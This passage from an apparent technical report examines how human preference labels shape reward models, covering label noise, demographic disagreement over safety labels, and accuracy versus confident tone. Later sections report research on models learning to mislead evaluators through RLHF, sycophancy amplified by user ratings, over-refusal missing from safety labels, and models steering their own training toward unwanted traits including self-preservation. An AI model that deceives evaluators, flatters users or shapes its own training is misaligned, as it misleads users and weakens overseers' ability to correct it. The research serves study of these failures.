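Wu then reversed some labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models of two sizes on it, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Wu estimated that the reward margin, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, fell by half when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

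Developers usually check pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, which makes the labels random, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the margin shrinks well before accuracy falls. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer drug answer A, and a random 30% of all labels are then reversed. The share favouring A becomes 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%. The fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. Corruption does harm when it changes which response scores higher, but a smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every gap halves, the developer can halve β, the strength of the RLHF penalty,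 and the best possible model will be the same.

Wu also found signs of that harm. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Their advantage over random picks shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared at 50%. But every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

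The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is worrying if annotators' answers are least stable when the responses are close. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator with no preference would get only about half of them wrong.

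Some researchers would handle unstable labels with a richer noise model, such as one that estimates a separate error rate for each annotator or item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible, but object that a single noise term treats a score with no opinion behind it, which should be discarded, the same as one that depends on wording, which may still contain information. Such a model would also work better if annotators rated some items more than once, because repeats help to distinguish annotators who waver from those who firmly hold a minority view.

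Repeats don't have to be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which at a 5% rate means each person must label at least 300 items. Even then, an annotator who repeats her choice 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% on 15 repeats. Pooling the project's 500 repeats would give the overall rate of consistent answers to within about 4 percentage points.

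## Safety and cultural sensitivity: how judgements differ between groups

Annotators who are each consistent over time can still disagree with one another. In judgements of whether a reply is safe or culturally considerate, it also matters who disagrees. A remark that most people find harmless may frighten or insult the people it is about, and a developer who asks few of those people may never find out. How much this distorts a reward depends on how strongly judgements are related to group membership.

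### What a safety label asks

A safety label usually combines the answers to several questions. Google researchers built the DICES dataset to study how different people judge the same chatbot conversations. Annotators answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). Eight questions covered serious and immediate harm, and four covered unfair bias, such as inciting hatred. One asked about misinformation and one about taking political positions. The last two covered company policy, such as whether the chatbot promoted a brand or a celebrity. A single "yes" made the overall label unsafe.

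Under this rule, a reply that recommends a brand of shoes gets the same overall label as one that explains how to injure somebody. The rule also magnifies small errors. An annotator with an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question will label 28% of harmless replies unsafe.

None of the 16 questions asks about over-refusal, which is declining a request the chatbot should have answered. A chatbot that politely refused everything would therefore do very well on this label. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals significantly lowered scores in PRISM, where people rated replies as a whole. A developer who trains on safety labels needs a separate measure of what users lose through over-refusal.

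Written policies still need interpretation, because words such as "serious", "immediate" and "controversial" are imprecise. One prompt in PluriHarms is a question about which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A nurse may need the answer, and a person in crisis may misuse it. A policy can list self-harm as a hazard without settling how a chatbot should respond to this question.

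Experts and ordinary annotators often answer the same questions differently. Google's in-house safety experts, who define the guidelines, also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% (about 105 conversations), while the reverse happened on 4%. The annotators may have missed violations of the policy or may have found it too strict, but the labels don't show which. A majority label can also count a conversation as safe even when 40% of annotators flagged it.

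### The "lynching tree" conversation

In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. The reply contains no threat or slur. Annotators may think the chatbot failed to recognise the phrase, or that it is cheering on a racist murder. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 US annotators called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure.

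| Annotators | Number | Said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| Black | 23 | 16 (70%) |
| Asian, Latine and multiracial | 56 | 36 (64%) |
| All | 104 | 61 (59%) |

Homan and colleagues suggest that Black annotators were more sensitive to the reference because of generations of violence against Black Americans. That is plausible, but the third row, calculated from the totals, complicates the explanation. Annotators who were neither Black nor White called the conversation unsafe almost as often as Black annotators did, so White annotators differed from everyone else in this pool.

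Groups this small support only rough conclusions. The gap between Black and White annotators is 34 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 60, so a gap probably exists but could be modest or very large. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration from a set of 350, in which chance alone would produce a few gaps this wide even if the two groups judged alike. The annotators were paid contractors, not a random sample, so the 70% does not estimate what share of Black Americans would object.

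A label can depend heavily on who gives it. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five people per conversation. Three annotators drawn at random from the 25 White annotators would produce a majority for "unsafe" 29% of the time, compared with 79% for three drawn from the 23 Black annotators and 63% for three drawn from the whole pool.

### Comparing agreement within and across groups

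To find out whether such gaps form a pattern, researchers need many people to judge the same items. The 350 DICES conversations came from a larger collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 US annotators, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial groups, and each annotator judged every conversation. They dropped 19 annotators for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. A second part of DICES has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from annotators in the United States and India.

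Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a way to test whether a group has a shared perspective. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha among the group's members, and a matching statistic for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The index divides by agreement with outsiders because high agreement within a group may only mean that the task is easy for everybody. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassign the demographic profiles among the annotators, recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. If few of the shuffled values are as extreme as the real one, the real one is probably not due to chance.

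Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant index on the 350 conversations. Several combinations of race and gender did.

| Group | Annotators | Agreement within | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

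White men agreed with each other because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed more with people outside their group than with each other, so a single result for "White annotators" would have described neither the men nor the women well. The low value for Asian women suggests that the category combines people with different views. Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together and found that South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to see a problem, while East Asian women were less likely to call a conversation unsafe.

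These results need caution. The group with the highest index has only nine members. Prabhakaran and colleagues examined about 20 groups, so chance could easily make one or two look significant, and only the index for White men survived their correction for multiple tests. Agreement is also low in every row. Even White men, the most distinctive group, had an alpha of only 0.218, so one White man's judgement was a poor predictor of another's.

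Which groups matter also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to D3, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. Age mattered by itself, and so did region, with an index of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. The highest index, 2.23, was for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries.

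Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a broad round of annotation to find the groupings with high index values, then recruiting along those lines. This would cost less than diversifying on every characteristic at once. But they score each characteristic by the highest index of any group within it. The highest of many noisy values tends to be too high, so a characteristic that splits people into many small groups will look more important than it is. The method could also miss a characteristic that matters, such as age, which had a strong effect in Homan and colleagues' analysis of the combined DICES data. The direction of that effect is unclear, because they write in the text that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings but in a figure caption that older annotators gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

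### How much a group label explains

Even in the lynching tree conversation, race only weakly predicts an individual annotator's judgement. Guessing that every Black annotator said "unsafe" and every White annotator did not would be correct for 32 of the 48 annotators, compared with 25 for guessing "unsafe" for everyone.

Homan and colleagues fitted a model to all of DICES using only the identity of the annotator and the conversation for each rating. It accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. This increase can understate the effect of demographics, because the first model already captured any steady tendency an annotator shares with her group. The added variables accounted for 28.1% by themselves, but that figure overstates the effect of demographics because it includes the phase of data collection, which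 had the largest effect. The phases involved different conversations as well as different people.

Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms around prompts that people disagree about. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, each meant to be more harmful than the last, and an algorithm selected the final 150, mostly from the middle levels. Average harm ratings rose with the intended level (a correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most from the middle of the scale upwards. Ratings were higher for prompts involving direct dangers, such as child harm, self-harm and crime, and lower for those involving psychological and social harms.

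The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. Race, income and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own.

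The comparison somewhat understates the influence of traits relative to prompts. Everyone rated the same deliberately wide range of prompts, so most of the variation had to come from the prompts. But the 6.9% may be too high, because the model fitted 24 predictors to just 100 people. All of them lived in the United States and rated prompts in English, so the study can't show how much nationality or language would add.

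An individual's past ratings were more useful. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 points when it saw the panel's average ratings instead. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people don't always rate similar prompts consistently.

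Group differences may be larger on particular kinds of content than on average. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language with a method that shrinks weak effects towards zero. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic predicted ratings by itself, but combinations of annotator and text characteristics did. In one dataset, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the D3 dataset, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution.

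Maurer and colleagues also split the D3 annotators into two random halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, so a pattern found in one carefully balanced panel may not hold in another. In another dataset, the only characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were whether annotators minded seeing the post and whether they thought a website should remove it. Both questions are so similar to the toxicity rating that they do little to explain it.

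*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, gender, income and political leaning explained only a limited share of the differences between annotators. Group membership can strongly affect how someone judges a particular slur or historical reference, but it is usually a poor substitute for asking that person for their judgement.

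### When one group chooses for another

PRISM tests what happens when some people's preferences decide which model everyone gets. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose their own topics, but the instructions steered some conversations towards their values and others towards subjects on which people in their community would disagree.

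The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

In a simulation, the researchers then drew 100 people from a single group, such as men or White people, found the model those 100 rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. People outside the group tended to be worse off. Averages can hide this. When 100 White Americans chose, the US sample as a whole seemed to do slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-White participants did worse.

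In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being preferred when shown with three others. This is above the 25% expected by chance, so participants' tastes overlapped, but more than half the time they would have preferred another model. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and the models date from 2023. PRISM is therefore better evidence that the choice of panel matters than of what people in any region want today.

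### Preferences for answers that nobody was shown

A diverse panel of annotators can't help if the answers they compare are all much the same. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, and the chatbot produces four replies, all secular. A religious annotator who would have liked a mention of faith still has to choose among them, and may pick the warmest or the shortest. The preference pair records that choice accurately, but the reward model learns something about warmth or length and nothing about religion, however many religious annotators the developer recruits.

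In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, measured how common this problem is. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose between four replies to each. The researchers had selected two replies that expressed opposite values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

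The study compared people with models on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. A reply at one end of a scale scored 0, a reply at the other end scored 1, and the balanced reply scored 0.5. Each person's position was the average score of the replies they chose. GPT-4o scored the answers of 21 models in the same way.

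In every country, people's scores were spread around the middle of the range between traditional and survival values at one end and secular-rational and self-expression values at the other. In English, all 21 models clustered at the secular-rational and self-expression end, and their scores matched only 41% of people's. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

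Zhang and colleagues' 41% is the share of people whose score on each of the two scales was at least as high as the lowest model score on that scale. These people were within or beyond the models' range, so the figure does not measure the share of answers that people liked.

The survey probably also exaggerates how much people vary. If the two scales were equally common among the requests, each person's position on a scale rests on about seven choices at most. Even if nobody had any leaning, seven random picks among the three selected replies would spread people's positions around the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores average over every request, which makes the models look more uniform. This difference in averaging can't explain why the models all lean the same way when people on average don't.

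The two scales leave out many differences in people's values. Someone may be devout and also care strongly about freedom of expression, or hold traditional views about family but not about work. The result also depends on how well the selected replies represented each value, because a clumsy "traditional" reply would lose votes because of its style. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scales don't cover all variation in values, but chose them because any useful preference dataset should at least capture differences this broad.

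Developers normally generate candidate answers independently, and Zhang and colleagues found that this rarely produces the missing ones. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained even one traditional answer. If every answer has the same probability p of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 15% of sets of four independent answers include at least one traditional answer, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. At that rate, each set would need about 23 answers for 60% of sets to include a traditional one, which is far too many for an annotator to compare.

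Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers. They asked one model to write all four together, so that each could differ from the ones before it, and told it that the answers should represent diverse values, without naming any. Coverage of survival values also rose, from 30% to 53%. The models could already write such answers but seldom did so by default.

Training experiments confirmed that the choice of candidates matters. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each end of the two scales. When the candidates were answers generated independently, even by 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. When the candidates were deliberately varied answers from one model, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o replaced the annotators and also judged the results, so the experiment shows that a reward can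 capture these preferences, but not that religious users would like the new replies. A model asked for diverse values might write a caricature of faith that believers dislike more than a plain secular answer.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see disagreements that a single label would hide.

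### Cultures and languages with few annotators

An answer can be safe and still be culturally wrong. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who shows a chatbot a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. Saying yes would hurt nobody, but the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds almost like the one for attending a funeral. By contrast, the project counts packing an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore as a safety matter, because bringing one in is illegal. Annotators for Pluralis, a set of 6,448 prompts from six places in Asia, therefore judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

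Local experts wrote these prompts from scratch, whereas many multilingual projects start from English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that safety models are now reported to cover up to 119 languages, but their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. Translation can't add a taboo that is missing from the English data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, adds that some harms change meaning in translation and that newer tests increasingly include locally written prompts.

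Local prompts still need local annotators, and projects often have very few. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), which covers Southeast Asia, 32 graduate students reviewed seven languages, with ten for Indonesian but only two each for Thai and Filipino. They had to pass an English test, which excludes many speakers. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which studies African languages, the researchers did all the annotation themselves. *IndicGuard* (2026) drew annotators from various regions of India and paid attention to caste and religion, but its data cover mainly ten major languages and under-represent smaller ones.

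With two annotators, a developer can't tell whether a disagreement is cultural or a mistake. Agreement is also hard to interpret. In Pluralis, alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. The higher figures could mean that the local norms are clear, or that the annotators were very similar people. Korean annotators agreed strongly on English prompts (above 0.9) and much less on Korean ones (about 0.5). Contractors judged the English versions, while nine of the project's own researchers, eight of them graduate students, judged the Korean ones. The gap may therefore reflect the change of annotators rather than cultural subtleties brought out by the Korean wording.

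A national panel can be narrow. In the Indian part of Pluralis, four people judged the replies in each language, and all the Hindi and Tamil judges were Hindu. Religious insensitivity was a more prominent concern in the Indian prompts than in those from other places. A Muslim or Christian Hindi speaker might well have judged some replies differently.

### Who should be on the panel

One argument for representative panels is that people notice dangers and insults that outsiders miss, as with the clock. The PRISM simulation also suggests that a panel from one group will often choose badly for others. Kirk and colleagues argue that, as a matter of justice, people affected by a technology should also have a say in it, even if their labels turn out much like everyone else's. They admit that annotation is a limited form of participation, because annotators don't usually share in the profits and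 a company can ask for their views without acting on them.

But a panel that mirrors the population can still leave out a minority's views. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of five will contain none of its members 59% of the time. When it does contain one, the other four can outvote her. Equal quotas, as in DICES, give small groups enough members to study, but the overall average then no longer describes the population. Maurer and colleagues suggest matching the panel to the content, for example by having many women of different backgrounds judge slurs aimed at women. This concentrates annotators where group differences are most likely to matter, but someone must first decide which group each item concerns.

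The main objection to recruiting annotators by group is that it encourages stereotyping. *Beyond Consensus* warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of applying a group's average to its individual members. Seven of the 23 Black annotators did not call the lynching tree conversation unsafe, so a developer who took any one of those seven as speaking for Black Americans would have got the group's majority view wrong. Li and colleagues caution that findings like theirs could help people profile individuals.

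The categories themselves can be arbitrary. Homan and colleagues estimated that annotators in their "Other" racial group were 2.6 times as likely as White annotators to give a rating other than "safe". That group had seven members: four Middle Eastern or North African people, one who chose "Other" and two who preferred not to state their race. The estimate therefore doesn't measure a shared perspective. This is a good reason not to predict a person's label from her group, but a weaker argument against recruiting widely, since a developer can recruit people from many backgrounds and use the label each person gives.

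Some critics object to putting certain safety questions to any panel of annotators. Whether Singapore bans e-cigarettes is a matter of law, and annotators' opinions of the ban don't change whether it is safe to pack one. Other questions, such as whether a chatbot may help to demean a small minority, can't be looked up in this way, but it still seems wrong to settle them by majority. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to legitimate feedback, since people may prefer things that harm themselves or others. Their examples include users who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can hurt those users.

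When annotators don't decide a question, someone else does. In DICES, one in-house expert wrote each label and a pool of five checked it, and the experts labelled about 105 conversations unsafe against the majority view of 104 annotators. A developer can train on the experts' labels and still collect the annotators' views to find rules that need review. The lynching tree conversation would be a good candidate for review whichever label the expert gave it.

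## Accuracy against confidence, tone and caution

Although a factual claim is right or wrong whoever reads it, an annotator with a few minutes for each comparison can't look up every claim in a medical answer, and on some points the evidence is unsettled. Even when she knows which answer is correct, she may have to weigh correctness against brevity, kindness or caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may want a cautious answer where safety is at stake but dislike it in casual conversation. Her label on a factual answer therefore reflects both what she believes is correct and how much she thinks correctness matters.

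### Two answers about grapefruit juice

A user who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks whether she can drink grapefruit juice. One answer is fluent and explains clearly that grapefruit raises the amount of the drug in the blood. It then says she can avoid the problem by drinking the juice in the morning and taking the tablet at night, which is wrong because the effect of the juice can last more than a day. A second, hedged answer correctly tells her to avoid the juice and adds that spacing the two won't help, but this advice is hard to find among reminders that people differ, doses differ and only a pharmacist can really say.

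As with the InstructGPT annotators, the choice may depend on whether the instructions put helpfulness or truthfulness first. Some instructions don't rank these qualities. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, gave annotators six criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and harmlessness, but no general rule for conflicts between them, so an annotator could follow the list faithfully and choose either answer.

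Instructions also affect how many annotators notice the error. In the invented figures below, 40% notice it on a quick read, and 90% notice it if they have to look up each medical claim. Annotators who miss the error choose the hedged answer 10% of the time. Those who notice it do so half the time under "helpfulness first" and every time under "accuracy first". The last column gives the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula would fit to these choices.

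| Instructions | Notice the error | Choose the correct answer | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first, quick read | 40% | 26% | −1.05 |
| Accuracy first, quick read | 40% | 46% | −0.16 |
| Helpfulness first, look up claims | 90% | 46% | −0.16 |
| Accuracy first, look up claims | 90% | 91% | 2.31 |

Here, the correct answer earns the higher reward only if the instructions tell annotators both to look up the claims and to put accuracy first. Annotators who miss the error believe they are choosing an accurate answer, even when told that accuracy comes first. Looking up the claims can reveal the error, but annotators may still choose the wrong answer because it is easier to read, if the instructions allow it.

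A cautious answer can also be inaccurate. If the hedged answer had called the interaction itself doubtful, it would have been wrong too, and an annotator who rewarded it for sounding careful would have made the same kind of mistake as one who rewarded the fluent answer for sounding sure.

### From a missed error to a trained habit

In a summary-checking experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, annotators missed errors even with no time limit. Confident writing can make them miss more. *The Polite Liar* (2025) asserts, without measuring it, that annotators often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. Because a preference pair doesn't include the annotator's reasons, the reward model learns whatever the preferred answers have in common. If those answers tend to sound confident, it will give high scores to confident answers, including wrong ones. Training then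 makes such answers more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this last step does harm. They studied sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but their result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If training reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the share of answers with the trait changes by

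p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the trait's share of answers before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose that before training the model gave the fluent answer about grapefruit 30% of the time and the hedged one 70% of the time. In the second row of the table, the fluent answer leads by only 0.16. With β at 0.1, that lead multiplies the fluent answer's odds by about five, and its share rises to 68%. If the model had known the fact well and made the mistake only 1% of the time, the share would rise to just under 5%.

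The size of annotators' preferences matters as well as their direction, so a few blatant errors that nearly all annotators catch can outweigh many subtle ones that most miss. Suppose annotators favour the sycophantic answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds of the sycophantic answer being preferred, which the reward gap reflects, is then about −0.09, so light training would slightly reduce sycophancy.

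Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others. The experiment involved no new annotators, so it can't show how much of the reward models' bias towards endorsing mistakes came from people's choices.

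### The first controlled demonstration

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show in a controlled experiment that training can make a model's errors harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

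Thirty-five evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each argument. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge the answers the models gave before and after RLHF. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging and earned more for correct verdicts.

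| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output. Evaluators were not putting in less effort; on programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work and 540 on the original's. The trained models cited invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model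 misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

Wen and colleagues computed the programming reward without human labels. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts. The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% therefore shows what can happen when a reward is based on people's shortcuts. The result comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

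### A challenge to the passage results

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, first posted in December 2025) describes serious flaws in the passage experiments. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right.

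Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The full text therefore made a large difference, but the older model or the way it was prompted may also explain part of the original result.

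In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that annotators with limited time can't check long documents either, and that many companies also truncate text in training. Their first point applies to facts that take a long time to check, because a judge without the evidence can only assess plausibility. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward model couldn't see the passage. The passage results therefore tell us about training with judges who lack the evidence, and they don't show what RLHF usually does.

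The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluations for either task, so it's unclear how much a properly trained model would mislead people.

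### When users' ratings became part of the reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can lead models to mislead people, and say it has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

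According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said that these ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the model's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

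OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could easily have the same bias as a reward based on ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release, even when the measurements look good.

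This is valuable evidence because it is the developer's own account of a failure in a widely used product. But OpenAI published no comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models. A user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent annotator may not share the belief.

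### Unwanted traits that come with good answers

An annotator might choose the fluent answer about grapefruit only because it is well organised, but her label will also reward the mistake about spacing. *Alignment Tampering*, published in May 2026, examines models whose best answers regularly share an unwanted trait. Hahm and colleagues argue that such a model can influence its own training, because annotators compare answers that the model wrote and their labels don't record why they preferred one. Despite its name, the effect doesn't require the model to intend it.

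Researchers trained a model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either helpful answers that kept mentioning AI or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and after further training on those rankings, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. In separate tests, picking the highest-scoring of several answers also amplified sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

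The researchers then checked whether people would make similar choices. Twenty people recruited through Prolific each saw 50 prompts with four answers and picked the best and the worst. The researchers excluded seven cases where someone had picked the same answer as both best and worst, which left 993. In 36.05% of these, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%. In the rest, both answers mentioned AI or neither did.

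The survey results confirm that human labels can carry the unwanted trait, but the quality gap between the answers made this almost inevitable. The researchers created the poor answers by telling a language model to order users to do harmful things without any warning, so sensible annotators would reject them whatever the other answers mentioned. Each prompt also had only one human annotator, so we can't tell from the survey how much people agreed. The researchers did not train a model on these human labels.

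Other tests in the paper are closer to ordinary training. When the answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the rest, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when the answers were similar in quality. Two models without the planted link also mentioned AI more often after training on the biased preferences, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the problem arises naturally. They also didn't test factual errors, so their results support the mechanism in the grapefruit example but don't show how often it occurs.

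Existing defences worked poorly. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model eventually slowed the spread of the trait, but it also slowed improvement in the answers. More robust reward models had a similar trade-off or didn't stop the spread. The researchers' own method for detecting affected prompts was wrong about 56% of the prompts it flagged.

### Helping annotators reward the correct answer

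One remedy is to score accuracy and style separately, so that polished writing can't obscure a factual error in a single overall score. Suppose a fluent answer gets 3 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for style, while a hedged one gets 5 and 2. With equal weights, the fluent answer wins by 8 to 7. If accuracy counts double, the hedged answer wins by 12 to 11. The developer still has to decide how much accuracy should matter, but must state that decision as a weight that others can examine.

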